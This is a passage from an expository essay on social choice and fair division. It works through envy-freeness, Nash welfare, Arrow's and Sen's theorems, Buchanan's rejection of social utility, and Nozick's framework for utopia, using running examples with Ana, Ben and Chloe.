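A bigger problem is that the division depends on the choice of reference bundle. If the bundle includes a full day off, Ana gets eight loaves instead of six, because she values leisure more than Ben does. If it is proportional to the average of what the two consume, she gets about 6.9. Egalitarian equivalence needs no welfare weights, but somebody still has to choose a reference bundle, and that choice can favour one person just as a weight can.

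A badly chosen reference bundle can even produce a result that looks unfair whatever people's tastes are. In the original wine and bread example, suppose the reference bundle contains only wine. Ana then gets all four bottles and 2.4 loaves, while Ben gets 1.6 loaves. Each is as well off as with 4.8 bottles and no bread, but Ana has more of both goods. For two people with convex preferences, making the reference bundle proportional to the total supply prevents this. With three or more people, in some economies every efficient, egalitarian-equivalent allocation gives one person at least as much of every good as another, and more of at least one. The rule's advantages are that efficient, egalitarian-equivalent allocations exist under weak assumptions, and that some versions ensure nobody loses when more goods become available.

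### Goods that nobody can split

If Ana and Ben both want the only painting, whoever doesn't get it will envy the other. Endriss (2010) notes in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* that giving it to neither of them would be envy-free, but that is a poor solution when both want it.

A weaker condition, *envy-freeness up to one good*, requires that if Ben envies Ana, removing some single item from her bundle would end his envy. *Position Fair Mechanisms Allocating Indivisible Goods* (2024) attributes it to Budish. Suppose Ana and Ben have three items to divide:

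| | Piano | Bicycle | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Ben | 7 | 3 | 1 |

Whoever doesn't get the piano will envy the person who does, even if they get both other items. But if Ana gets only the piano, removing it leaves her with nothing for Ben to envy, so the weaker condition holds.

That division gives utilities of 8 and 4, whose product, 32, is the highest possible. The sum of utilities would be higher if Ana also got the lamp. If we double Ana's numbers, the sum is highest when she gets all three items, and Ben would still envy her if any one item were removed from her share. The original division still has the highest product.

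The example illustrates a general result. Ioannis Caragiannis and colleagues proved that maximising the product of utilities, as Nash did for bargaining, always gives a division that is efficient and envy-free up to one good. In *A Characterization of Maximum Nash Welfare for Indivisible Goods*, Suksompong (2022) calls this arguably one of the most important results in the theory of fair division.

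The proof is short when the product is positive. Suppose that Ben would still envy Ana after the removal of any single item from her bundle. Each item makes up some share of the bundle's value to Ana and some share of its value to Ben. Both sets of shares add up to 100 per cent, so at least one item that Ben values has a share no larger for Ana than for him. If that share is, for example, 20 per cent for both, giving the item to Ben leaves Ana with 80 per cent of her utility. Ben still has less than he thinks Ana's original bundle was worth, so the item makes up more than 20 per cent of his new utility. His old utility was therefore less than 80 per cent of his new one. The transfer has increased the product, so the original division didn't maximise it.

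Suksompong showed that, among rules that maximise a sum of some function of each agent's utility, only maximising the product of utilities always achieves envy-freeness up to one good. (Maximising the product is equivalent to maximising the sum of the logarithms.) *Extending the Characterization of Maximum Nash Welfare* (2023) generalises this result to rules that maximise any function of the agents' utilities. According to *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* (2026), the result still holds if we allow the removal of any fixed number of goods instead of one.

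These results justify the product without appealing to threats or fallbacks. The formula needs no welfare weights, but it does need more than rankings, because squaring one person's utilities can change the result. The guarantee also assumes that a bundle's value is the sum of its items' values, which is false for a left shoe and a right shoe.

Envy-freeness up to one good also guarantees little when one item matters more than all the others. Ben values Ana's piano at 7 and his whole share at 4, so it may be little comfort that he wouldn't envy her without the piano. Spliddit, a website that has helped hundreds of thousands of people divide goods since 2014, nonetheless uses the product rule.

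### Arrangements with nothing to swap

To apply no-envy to P, Q, R and S, we would have to know what Ana, Ben and Chloe each get under them. Ben's utility under P is 2 and Ana's is 10, but this does not show that he envies her, because his 2 measures how he rates his own share and the table doesn't show how he would rate hers. Equal utilities don't rule out envy either, since all three have 5 under R and Ben might still prefer Ana's room.

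If the arrangements differ only in who gets which room and how much rent each person pays, we can get the missing information by asking Ben whether he would rather have Ana's room at Ana's rent. But if P is a constitution or a ban on music after ten o'clock, all three live under the same rule, and Ana has no separate share for Ben to prefer. Endriss points out that most fairness and efficiency criteria apply to any kind of agreement, but that envy-freeness requires separate bundles.

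Even when each person has a separate bundle, the test for envy may be ambiguous if people care about what others have. If Ana likes Ben's share but wants him to be happy, she might refuse to swap with him and yet welcome a copy of what he has. Thomson treats swapping and copying as different comparisons. The standard theory assumes that people care only about their own bundles, so there is no need to choose between the two.

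Thomson considers an economy with one private good and one public good that everyone enjoys in the same amount. Because people's shares can differ only in the private good, a division is envy-free exactly when everyone has the same amount of it, whatever their preferences.

Suppose Ana and Ben have €10 each and can spend it on themselves or on a shared garden. Each euro spent on the garden is worth 20 cents to Ana and 90 cents to Ben. As long as both have money left, they both gain from adding another euro if Ana pays 15 cents of it and Ben pays 85. The only division that is both efficient and envy-free has each of them spend all €10 on the garden, which is then worth €4 to Ana and €18 to Ben. Ana doesn't envy Ben, because they have the same garden and neither has any money left, but she would have been better off keeping her €10 and having no garden.

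## The view that a society has no utility function

Adding utilities, bargaining and testing for envy are all ways of finding an arrangement that is best, or at least fair, for Ana, Ben and Chloe together. The economist James Buchanan thought it was a mistake to ask what is best for a group. In a 1954 article excerpted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2017), he wrote that voting and the market rest on a philosophy of individualism "which presumes no social utility". A traffic jam has no destination of its own, even though every driver in it does. If societies are like that, it is a mistake to ask what a society optimises.

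### Only individuals have ends

A guide to Buchanan's work from Essential Scholars (2023) explains that, for him, a change improves "the welfare of a group" only if it is a Pareto improvement. Buchanan would therefore reject the question of whether P or Q is better for the group.

He and Gordon Tullock developed this view in *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They start by presuming that only individuals choose. A group decision is just the result of applying an agreed rule to individual choices, so they see no reason to expect the results to be orderly, or to call them irrational if they aren't.

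Suppose three residents disagree about how many police officers their town should hire. Ana wants 10, Ben wants 20 and Chloe wants 60, and each prefers numbers closer to their own. Majority voting leads to 20, because at least two of the three prefer it to any other number. If the town adds officers only while everyone agrees, it stops at 10, and if it averages the three answers, it hires 30. So "the town wants 20 officers" describes the voting rule as much as the residents. For this reason, Buchanan and Tullock warn against applying the laws of individual demand to groups. If police wages fell, a voter would probably vote for more officers, but whether the town hired more would depend on the other voters and on the rule.

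In *Kinds of Order in Society* (reprinted 1981), Friedrich Hayek calls a multitude of people a society when their activities are mutually adjusted, which does not require a shared goal. A farmer and a baker, for example, can plan around each other's actions while wanting different things. Hayek (1968) proposed keeping the word "economy" for orders that serve specified ends and calling the market order a "catallaxy". A household or firm would be an economy in this sense, but a country's markets would not.

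Another *Quotation of the Day* (2017) reports Buchanan's 1988 argument that individuals' values are the only ones that matter because they are the only ones that exist. A utilitarian can accept that only individuals have values. Harsanyi said that every social welfare function belongs to some individual, so a follower of his who ranks Q above R is giving her own opinion, not society's. We can also describe how several individuals are doing together, just as we can calculate the average height of a school class even though only individuals have heights.

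An average height requires a common unit, however, and Buchanan denied that utility has one. His case against social utility therefore seems to depend more on Robbins's older claim that nobody can compare different people's gains than on the claim that only individuals have ends. Buchanan and Tullock also allow that discussing a group's goals may be useful if its members widely share them and accept some way of settling conflicts between them. They object to assuming such agreement where people want different things.

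### Cycles and Arrow's theorem

If societies did have utility functions, we might expect to be able to construct one from the members' preferences. A puzzle that Condorcet described in 1785 shows why this is difficult. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Chloe can spend a building fund on a roof, a garden or a kitchen, and rank the options like this:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Roof | Garden | Kitchen |
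| Ben | Garden | Kitchen | Roof |
| Chloe | Kitchen | Roof | Garden |

Ana and Chloe prefer the roof to the garden, Ana and Ben prefer the garden to the kitchen, and Ben and Chloe prefer the kitchen to the roof. Each option therefore loses to another by two votes to one. No utility function can represent these majority preferences, because it would have to assign the roof a higher number than the garden, the garden a higher number than the kitchen, and the kitchen a higher number than the roof.

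Majority voting does not always produce a cycle. For P, Q, R and S, it ranks R and S equal first, then Q, then P. This matches Chloe's ranking, although she is not a dictator. The vote avoids a cycle because we can order the arrangements P, R, S, Q so that each person's utility rises to a peak and then falls, apart from Chloe's tie between R and S. Duncan Black showed in the 1940s that majority rule works well for such "single-peaked" preferences.

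Arrow asked whether any rule could always produce a consistent ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states his conditions in the form that has become standard:

- *Unrestricted domain.* The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- *Social ordering.* The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- *Weak Pareto.* If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does society.
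- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* Society's ranking of any two options depends only on how the individuals rank those two. (Nash's axiom has the same name but is a different condition.)
- *Non-dictatorship.* Nobody is a dictator.

Arrow proved that with at least three options and at least two people, but not infinitely many, no rule satisfies all five.

Independence is the least obvious of these. Suppose that, instead of voting on pairs, each person gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their third. In the example, each option gets three points. If Ana moves the kitchen above the garden, the kitchen has four points and the roof still has three. Society now ranks the kitchen above the roof, which independence rules out because nobody has changed their mind about those two.

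In the proof, a group is *decisive* for one option over another if society prefers the first whenever all the group's members prefer it and everyone else prefers the second. By the Pareto condition, the three of them together are decisive for any option over any other. The rest of the proof has two steps.

1. *Power over one pair spreads to every pair.* Suppose that Ana alone is decisive for the roof over the garden, and add a lift to the options. Let Ana rank them lift, roof, garden, kitchen. Let Ben and Chloe prefer the lift to the roof, the garden to the roof, and the garden to the kitchen. Society must put the lift above the roof and the garden above the kitchen, because everyone does, and the roof above the garden, because Ana is decisive. A consistent ranking must then put the lift above the kitchen. But we have not said how Ben and Chloe rank the lift against the kitchen, and by independence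 their other preferences are irrelevant to that comparison. So Ana gets her way on it whatever they want. Similar arguments cover the remaining pairs.
2. *Decisive groups shrink.* Suppose that Ana and Ben together are decisive on every pair, and give all three people their rankings from the table. Ana and Ben prefer the garden to the kitchen, so society does too. If society also ranks the roof above the kitchen, it sides with Ana alone, since Ben and Chloe both prefer the kitchen. If it doesn't, the garden is above the kitchen and the kitchen is at least level with the roof, so the garden is above the roof. Society then sides with Ben alone, since Ana and Chloe both prefer the roof. Either way, one of the two is decisive without the other.

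Whenever we split a decisive group in this way, one of its two parts is decisive. If we start with everybody and keep splitting the decisive part, we eventually reach one person who is decisive on some pair, and by the first step that person is a dictator.

Sen (1999) recalls in *The Possibility of Social Choice* that Arrow's theorem led to a general pessimism about welfare economics, because all its conditions looked so mild. Buchanan rejected one of them, the requirement of a social ordering. He and Tullock see it as a standard of rationality borrowed from individuals, and they deny that a group should have to meet it. If they are right, a majority cycle doesn't show that democracy has failed. It may even be an advantage, since a losing side that can hope to win next time has a reason to keep to the rules.

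The theorem also doesn't prove that there is no such thing as the will of the people, although the blog that quotes Buchanan says it does. It concerns rules that must work for every combination of preferences, and a particular society's preferences may let majority voting rank the options without trouble, as with P, Q, R and S. It also allows rules to use only people's rankings, and some rules that compare utilities between people satisfy the other conditions. In 1952, Ian Little rejected independence and any condition like it. He said that if people's tastes change, we should expect a new social ranking, but it need not resemble the old one in any particular way.

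### Choosing over time

Even a group of two that is willing to add up its members' utilities can have trouble being consistent. Jackson and Yariv (2011) illustrate this in *Collective Dynamic Choice* with a couple who share everything but differ in patience.

Suppose that Ana and Ben get the same immediate utility from whatever their household consumes. Ana's discount factor is 0.5, which means that each period of waiting halves the value of a benefit to her, while Ben's is 0.9. Ana would always rather have 10 than wait one more period for 14, because 14 × 0.5 is only 7. Ben would always rather wait, because 14 × 0.9 is 12.6. If the household adds their utilities with equal weights, it gets these totals:

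| The household chooses between | Total for 10 | Total for 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 now and 14 in period 1 | 20 | 19.6 |
| 10 in period 1 and 14 in period 2 | 14 | 14.84 |
| 10 in period 10 and 14 in period 11 | 3.50 | 4.40 |

The household takes the 10 when it is available now, but prefers to wait for the 14 when both are in the future. If it plans to wait in period 10 but recalculates when that period arrives, the totals are again 20 and 19.6, so it takes the 10. The household abandons its plan even though neither Ana's nor Ben's preferences have changed.

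The reversal occurs because Ana discounts distant benefits to almost nothing. She weights a unit of utility ten periods ahead at about 0.001, while Ben weights it at about 0.35, so his patience determines the total. The household's discount factor is 0.7 for the first period, the average of Ana's and Ben's, and rises towards 0.9 for later periods. Psychologists and economists call this pattern present bias when they find it in individuals.

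Giving all the weight to one of them removes the reversal, since the household then always takes the 10, like Ana, or always waits, like Ben. If Ana has a small weight, such as a tenth, she no longer affects the choice between 10 and 14, but other choices still reverse. The household would take 10 now over 11.5 in the next period, but would prefer the 11.5 if both were ten periods further away.

Jackson and Yariv prove that this problem is not limited to adding utilities. If the members have different discount factors, any time-consistent collective utility function that respects unanimous preferences must follow one member's preferences alone. Any voting rule that respects unanimity and has no dictator will also produce cycles, unless the available choices are very restricted. Jackson and Yariv note that their result resembles Mongin's theorem about agents who disagree about the facts, in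 which probabilities play the role of discount factors.

In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (2014), Jackson and Yariv asked participants to act as "social planners", choosing for other people who discounted the future at different rates. Three-quarters of the planners were present-biased, and fewer than 2 per cent were time-consistent. About a third chose like pure utilitarians, while the rest also cared to some degree about how the benefits were distributed. So people who try to account for several other people's preferences tend to produce the reversals that the theory predicts.

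The household could avoid changing its mind by keeping the weights it set for each period when it made the plan. In period 10, it would still multiply Ana's utility by 0.001 and Ben's by 0.35, and so it would wait for the 14. This is consistent, and neither of them is formally a dictator. But Ana would have only about 0.3 per cent of the total weight by then, and her share would keep falling. She might well object that a calculation from ten periods ago should not count for more than what she wants now.

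Inconsistency alone doesn't prove that a group has no ends. Jackson and Yariv suggest that a person's present bias could come from competing motives within them. Buchanan and Tullock mention experiments that cast doubt on whether individuals have consistent rankings, but still assume consistency because they think every theory of human organisation needs that assumption. If Ana can have ends despite sometimes breaking her plans, so could a household that does the same. The theorems are better evidence for the narrower claim that a group's choices need not fit any single utility function, even when each member's do.

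### What a market maximises

Economists have often credited markets with serving society's interests even though no participant intends to. Buchanan objected to describing this as if society had an objective. In a 1987 paper that Cafe Hayek (2017) quotes, he argues that market prices are a constraint everyone faces while pursuing their own ends, rather than a social scale of values, so only individuals, not the economy as a whole, can "economize".

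However, Takashi Negishi proved in 1960 that, under standard assumptions, the outcome of a competitive market maximises a weighted sum of the agents' utilities. The weights depend on what the agents own.

Suppose Ana has 90 of the 100 available units of goods and Ben has 10, and each person's utility is the natural logarithm of what they have. A little more is worth about 1/90 per unit to Ana and 1/10 per unit to Ben. If this division maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, shifting a small amount from one to the other must leave the sum unchanged, so Ana's weight divided by 90 must equal Ben's divided by 10. If the weights add up to one, they are 0.9 for Ana and 0.1 for Ben.

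With equal weights, moving goods from Ana to Ben would raise the sum of their utilities, because taking one unit from her lowers her utility by 0.011 and giving it to him raises his by 0.095. The market outcome maximises the weighted sum only because Ana's utility has nine times the weight of Ben's. Each person's weight still equals their share of total wealth when there are several goods and tastes differ, provided that utilities are weighted averages of logarithms.

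If Ana and Ben had 50 units each, their weights would be equal, and if they had 99 and 1, the weights would be 0.99 and 0.01. In each case we find the weights by working backwards from the outcome. Jackson and Yariv (2018) note in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents* that every Pareto optimal allocation maximises some weighted sum when the agents' utility functions are concave, meaning that extra goods bring them diminishing gains. Maximising such a sum therefore shows that a market outcome is efficient, but gives no further reason to approve of it. Buchanan can accept Negishi's theorem, because no one in the market chose the weights or tried to maximise the weighted sum.

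We can say that the weights favour Ana only if we assume that the two logarithms measure utility on the same scale, because dividing Ben's utilities by nine would make the weights equal. Someone who rejects comparisons of utility between people therefore cannot use Negishi's weights as evidence that the market is biased towards the rich.

### Representative consumers

Macroeconomists often replace millions of consumers with a single *representative agent*, whose choices match the sum of theirs. If such an agent existed, its utility function might seem to be the one Buchanan said a society lacks. In *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, Kirman (1992) argues that this approach is unjustified and often gives wrong answers.

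Total demand need not look like any single person's demand, even if every consumer is rational. Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed in the 1970s that only a few properties of individual demand are sure to carry over to total demand, such as its dependence on relative prices alone. As a result, a society may buy one collection of goods when it could have afforded another, and later buy the second when it could have afforded the first. A rational consumer with a definite preference between them would never do this. Kirman and Karl-Josef Koch found that the problem remains even if everyone has identical preferences and almost the same income.

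A representative agent is not a reliable guide to welfare, even when its choices match the consumers' combined choices. Kirman reports a numerical example from Michael Jerison (1984) with two consumers who have fixed shares of total income. The representative agent prefers what it buys in situation *a* to what it buys in situation *b*, but both consumers prefer what they buy in *b*. Anyone who treated the agent's utility as society's welfare would therefore recommend *a*, against both consumers' preferences.

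Checking what people could afford in the two situations is not enough to reveal this conflict. If both consumers prefer their purchases in *b*, neither could have afforded those purchases in *a*, or they would have bought them then. The representative agent therefore could not have afforded the total in *a* either. Its preference for *a* appears only when we fit a utility function to its choices at many other prices and incomes. Such a function can predict what a society will buy and still rank situations in a way that none of its members would accept. *Social welfare and the unrepresentative representative consumer* (2023) is one later study of the problem.

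Jackson and Yariv ask instead whether a group's average utility can have the same general form as its members' utilities. When each person has their own goods, this requires utility to be linear in the goods, so that the tenth loaf is worth as much as the first. Logarithmic utility doesn't meet this requirement. If Ana has 90 and Ben has 10, their average utility is the logarithm of 30. A representative agent with logarithmic utility and their average holding of 50 would therefore seem much better off than they are. Its utility would also stay the same if Ana and Ben moved to 50 each, although their average utility would rise.

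When people share the same goods, utilities don't have to be linear, but most of the forms that economists use still fail. Suppose Ana and Ben differ only in their risk aversion, which on a standard measure is 0.2 for Ana and 0.8 for Ben, however much they have. If we add their utilities with equal weights, the group's risk aversion is 0.5 when they share one unit of consumption and about 0.24 when they share a hundred. The group's risk aversion is therefore not constant even though each member's is, just as the household's discount factor was not constant.

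Researchers who study groups can easily overlook the difference between a group's behaviour and that of its members. *Collective Choice May Tell Nothing About Anyone’s Individual Preferences* warns that a population whose members all follow one theory of choice may behave as if it followed a rival theory, and that larger samples and repeated studies cannot reveal that researchers have attributed the wrong theory to the members. A group can also behave more regularly than its members. Kirman cites Werner Hildenbrand, who showed that under some distributions of income, total demand for a good always falls as its price rises, even though this need not be true of each consumer's demand.

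### A society must still choose

The members of a society still have to choose between arrangements, even if Buchanan is right that societies have no utility functions. Ana, Ben and Chloe will live under some arrangement, and a country will have some tax code. In his Nobel lecture, Sen lists questions that people ask about societies whatever their theory of social utility, such as how to measure poverty when poor people's circumstances differ, or how much to value the natural environment. He thinks we need a way to answer them that takes account of different people's interests. According to The New York Review of Books, much of his later book *Rationality and Freedom* answers critics, including Buchanan, who reject the idea of social choice.

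If a change counts as an improvement only when nobody loses, the result depends on where the group starts. If the three already live under P, Ana will veto any change, and if they had started with Q, Ben would have. As a decision rule, this test therefore benefits whoever likes the existing arrangement. Arrow defended his demand for a social ranking partly on these grounds, arguing that a democracy without one may be unable to leave a status quo that no longer suits it.

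Majority voting can favour somebody too, even when the majority's preferences make no option best. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe vote on the building fund in two rounds, with the winner of the first facing the remaining option. If the first vote is between the garden and the kitchen, the garden wins and then loses to the roof, which is Ana's first choice. If the first vote is between the kitchen and the roof, the garden wins in the end, and if it is between the roof and the garden, the kitchen does. In each case the option left out of the first round wins, so whoever sets the order of voting can choose the result.

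Refusing to weigh gains against losses can also make everybody worse off. Suppose one proposal would cost Ana €1 and give Ben €3, and another would cost Ben €1 and give Ana €3. If each has a veto and they consider the proposals separately, Ana blocks the first and Ben blocks the second. Accepting both would leave each €2 better off. A group that maximised total money would accept both.

Buchanan and Tullock have a good answer to this case. They say collective choice is a continuing process, so people can trade their votes on one decision for votes on another. Ana and Ben don't need a social utility function to agree to support each other's proposals. But vote trading only works for people who have something to offer. If Ana is content with P, and Ben and Chloe control nothing else she wants, they have nothing to trade for her agreement to a change.

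Buchanan can still insist that something can favour a person without having an objective. Rain favours farmers over people on holiday without trying to help anyone. This seems correct as far as it goes, so critics shouldn't infer from an unequal result that somebody designed it. But people make voting rules and property laws and can change them. Once Ana knows that the veto keeps P in place, she is choosing by her own utility function when she defends the veto, and Ben and Chloe can ask her to justify that choice.

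For Buchanan, the justification would have to come from general agreement on the rules themselves. That brings back the problem of fallbacks, because Ana can refuse as long as she does well without an agreement. If the three cannot agree on one set of rules, they might do better to live under different ones. Nozick, who also denied that societies choose, proposed a framework of many communities that would allow this.

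## The view that each agent should get a society of its own choosing

If Ana lived under P, Ben under Q and Chloe under either R or S, their utilities would be 10, 10 and 5. No shared arrangement gives any of them more, so moving from any of the four to separate societies would be a Pareto improvement. Nobody would have to choose welfare weights or strike a bargain. This assumes that each of them would like an arrangement just as much without the other two in it.

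Nozick developed this idea in the last chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A utopia should be the best of all possible worlds, but he points out that the best world for me will not be the best for you. He uses a thought experiment to work out how a world could still be the best for everyone in it.

### Imagining worlds and leaving them

Suppose you can create a world and its inhabitants just by imagining them. Everyone you imagine can stay in your world or leave for one they create the same way, and the inhabitants of that world can do the same. If people leave, your world carries on without them, and you may want to leave it too. A world is stable if everyone in it chooses to stay. Nobody in a stable world can imagine another stable world they would rather live in, so each inhabitant is in the best one by their own standards.

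Ana cannot use this power to become an absolute monarch, because her subjects would leave together for the same world without her, where they would be better off. More generally, no group within a stable world could make all its members better off by seceding. Nozick compares this condition to what economists call the *core*, the set of outcomes in which no group could make all its members better off using only its own resources.

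Ana might try to get round this by imagining subjects who want nothing more than to serve her. Nozick therefore forbids her to describe a world in such a way that its inhabitants' wish to live there follows logically from the description, or follows causally as far as she knows. Without this restriction, a world of contented slaves could be stable.

### What a member can demand

Separation is less attractive if people need each other. Suppose Ana values P at 10 only because Ben does the cooking and repairs, and would value it at 4 without him. If he leaves for Q, she is better off living alone under R, which gives her 5. The three then get 5, 10 and 5. Separation is no longer a Pareto improvement on P, since Ana loses half her utility.

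She could try paying Ben to stay. Suppose money transfers utility between them at a rate of one for one. His presence is worth 5 to her, but he would lose 8 by staying, because he gets 2 under P and would get 10 under Q. She can't offer enough, so he leaves. If living alone under Q were worth only 6 to him, he would stay for any payment above 4.

Nozick argues that competition would push this payment up towards 5. If Ana offers 4.2, someone who values Ben's work equally can offer 4.5, and a third person 4.8. Ben can imagine as many rival communities as he likes in the thought experiment. Nozick concludes, without a formal proof, that everyone in a stable world receives their marginal contribution, meaning the difference their membership makes to the others.

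To reach this conclusion, he assumes for the moment that a single utility function can represent a whole group. This assumption causes no problem when the group is just Ana, but a community of a hundred people would have to decide how to weigh its members' gains and losses before it could work out how much it valued a newcomer. Separate societies therefore avoid the problem of merging utility functions only if each society has one member or its members already agree.

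Payment by contribution is also bad for people who can contribute little. Ana could bake ten loaves a day and Ben one, so sharing equally would have given them 5.5 each if both worked. Ana could do better by joining a community that let her keep all ten. Nozick allows communities to share equally if every member agrees, and allows people to give away what they earn. But anyone who disagrees with equal sharing can leave and take their output with them, so Ben depends on Ana's generosity or her belief in equality.

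Members can also gain from a community without making the others worse off, for instance by enjoying their company. Nozick thinks this makes stable worlds more likely, and he expects people to prefer living among others with different talents to being the only talented person among admirers. But he admits he hasn't shown that stable worlds exist. If the total utility of a community with *n* members were *n*², an equal split would give each member *n*, and everyone would keep moving to larger communities.

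Small groups can be unstable too. Suppose a household is worth 12 in total to its members, whether it contains any two of Ana, Ben and Chloe or all three. If all three live together and split this equally, each gets 4, so Ana and Ben can leave and get 6 each. Chloe can then offer Ana 7 and keep 5 for herself, but Ben can make Ana or Chloe a better offer in turn, because under any division some pair can do better on its own.

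### Two definitions of stability

Nozick's definition of stability is circular, because it counts a world as stable if nobody in it can imagine a better world that is also stable. He recognises the problem but does not solve it. Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, defends the definition by expanding it step by step. A world is stable if nobody in it prefers another world, or if every world that somebody prefers is unstable because someone there prefers a stable third world, and so on. Bader accepts that this sequence of conditions may never end, but doesn't consider that a problem.

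It does become a problem when worlds compete. Suppose that P, Q, R and S are the only possible worlds and that all three people live in each of them. If we call P stable, then Q, R and S are unstable, because Ana would leave them for P. P is then stable by the definition, since the worlds that Ben and Chloe prefer to it are all unstable. But we could equally start by calling R stable. Q and S would then be unstable because Ana prefers R, and P would be unstable because Ben does. The same reasoning works for Q and S. Any one of the four could therefore be the stable world under the definition, which doesn't determine which one is.

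The circular definition can also classify a miserable world as a utopia. Suppose there are only three possible worlds. In the first, Ana lives alone in a freezing hut. In the second, she shares a warm flat with Chloe. In the third, Chloe lives alone by the sea and Ana is absent. Ana prefers the flat to the hut, and Chloe prefers the sea to the flat. The world by the sea is stable, and Chloe would leave the flat for it, so the flat is unstable. The hut is therefore stable, because the only world Ana prefers to it is unstable.

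We can avoid both results by calling a world stable only if nobody in it can imagine a better one, whether or not the better one would last. The hut then fails the test, as do P, Q, R and S. This seems closer to what "the best world for each of us" means. But there may be no stable world for Ana if everything she wants depends on people who would rather be elsewhere.

### Real communities

For the real world, Nozick proposes a "framework" in which people can form many different communities, join any that will admit them, and leave when they wish. He equates this framework with the minimal state, which protects people's rights against force and theft but does not redistribute income or try to make people virtuous. A community within it could still be socialist, as long as its members joined voluntarily.

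One of Nozick's reasons for letting people choose their own society is that they differ too much for a single kind to suit them all. Another is that nobody knows enough to design the best society, even if there is one. He asks the reader to picture cavemen planning the best possible society for all time, and asks whether we are much better placed to do so. He prefers a process that generates many communities and lets people leave the bad ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* calls this a discovery procedure and compares it to John Stuart Mill's "experiments in living".

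Real people, however, can't create the companions they want, and finding out about other communities and moving to them is a burden. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe live under S, where Ben has 7. He could have 10 elsewhere, but he would lose 4 by moving, so he stays. His staying doesn't show that S is the best arrangement for him. Bader concludes that stability is evidence of utopia only where neither the burden of moving nor coercion explains why people stay. Nozick recognises that some communities may also keep their members ignorant of the alternatives.

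Communities also affect their neighbours. If Ben's community allows brass bands to practise at midnight next door to Ana's, her utility under P may fall well below 10, and living in separate societies hasn't ended their dispute about noise. They still need a rule that applies to both communities, and that rule is a social arrangement they must share. It could favour Ana's sleep or Ben's music, and neither of them can escape it by founding another community nearby.

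People's choices may be evidence of what they want. According to the encyclopedia, Nozick asked in a 1978 essay how many people would choose socialism if they had attractive socialist and non-socialist options. He thought Israel came close to offering that choice, and noted that about 6 per cent of its adults had chosen to live on a kibbutz. This is weak evidence about support for equality, because someone who wants a more equal country may not want to live in a small collective community, and because a kibbutz can't tax the rich people outside it.

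### Whether this justifies a minimal state

Bader finds three arguments for the minimal state in Nozick's chapter, and rejects all of them as independent justifications.

On one reading, the minimal state is inspiring because it makes stable communities possible. Bader grants that people may find their own communities inspiring, but the framework that contains them will appeal mainly to those who already value diversity or the freedom to choose. Someone who values neither may find it dull or even repellent. Many larger states also leave room for experimental communities, so the argument doesn't favour a minimal one.

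Another argument is that everyone can endorse the minimal state because it is compatible with all of them living in whatever communities they want, whereas any further restriction might rule out somebody's favourite. Bader accepts this argument, but it sets only an upper limit on the state, so having no state at all might be just as good. It also doesn't settle who owns what, which a minimal state must know to stop theft.

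The standard of success is worse still, since it depends only on whether existing people would rather belong to another community. A ruler could meet it by killing or brainwashing everyone who was dissatisfied. It also conflicts with Nozick's own account of rights. Suppose Ben signs a contract to stay with Ana for ten years and regrets it after two. Nozick's theory lets her hold him to the contract, but he won't be in his best community until he leaves.

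The remaining argument treats the minimal state as the best means of approaching utopia. Bader replies that this depends on the facts, since a larger state might do better by helping people pay to move, or by coordinating a group whose members would all like to leave but don't want to go first.

If the state can't satisfy everyone, it also has to decide whose satisfaction matters more. In Bader's example, a community can survive only if one reluctant member stays. Suppose ten people like Ana each get a utility of 10 if Ben keeps working for them and 5 if he leaves, and that they can't compensate him for staying. Forcing him to stay would lower his utility by 8 but prevent them from losing 50 in total, so a state that added utilities with equal weights would force him. Nozick's theory of rights forbids this, but he meant the argument from utopia to support the minimal state without relying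 on that theory.

### Preferences about how other people live

Bader concedes that the minimal state can guarantee to accommodate only self-regarding preferences, which are about the community a person belongs to. Ana can live under P while Ben lives under Q, but if she also wants Ben to live under P, they can't both have everything they want. Nozick calls people who would force their ideal on others "imperialists". They may run a community on imperialist principles, provided they don't force anyone to join.

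According to Bader, Fowler objected in *Stability and Utopia* (1980) that the minimal state forces its own ideals on communities that reject them. Bader agrees, but points out that this is true of any framework some people don't want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Nozick could answer imperialists by arguing that nobody knows enough about the good life to justify imposing it. That may persuade an imperialist who has doubts, but one who is certain, or who simply enjoys ruling, has no reason to accept it.

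Sen proved in 1970 that preferences about other people's lives cause trouble even if each person controls only one small private matter. He imagined a prude, a man with the opposite tastes, and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. With Ana as the prude and Ben as the other reader, the rankings are:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Nobody reads it | Ana reads it | Ben reads it |
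| Ben | Ana reads it | Ben reads it | Nobody reads it |

Ana hates the book, but would rather read it herself than let it corrupt Ben. Ben would enjoy reading it, but would enjoy it even more if Ana had to read it.

If the choice is between Ana reading the book and nobody reading it, a liberal would leave the decision to Ana, who would rather nobody read it, so "nobody" beats "Ana". If the choice is between Ben and nobody, the decision is Ben's, and he would rather read it, so "Ben" beats "nobody". But both prefer Ana reading it to Ben reading it, so by the Pareto principle "Ana" beats "Ben", and every option loses to another.

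Sen showed that no rule that works for all possible preferences can both respect unanimous preferences and let at least two people each decide one such pair of options. Beyond these conditions, the proof requires only that the rule never produce a cycle like this one. It doesn't need Arrow's independence condition or a complete social ranking. Buchanan's reply to Arrow, that societies don't need consistent rankings, is therefore less useful here, because Ana and Ben still need to know who gets the book.

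Nozick replied that rights remove some options before any social ranking begins, and do not themselves rank outcomes. Ana exercises her right by not reading the book and Ben exercises his by reading it, which leaves society nothing to decide. This avoids the contradiction, but Ben reads the book although both of them would prefer that Ana read it instead. Nozick has in effect given up the Pareto principle for such cases.

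Allan Gibbard suggested in 1974 that people should be able to trade their rights. Ana could promise to read the book if Ben promises not to, an outcome both prefer. Sen doubted that this solved the problem, because both have an incentive to cheat. Ana would still rather not read the book, and Ben would still like to. Somebody would have to check what each does in private, which a liberal might find worse than the original conflict.

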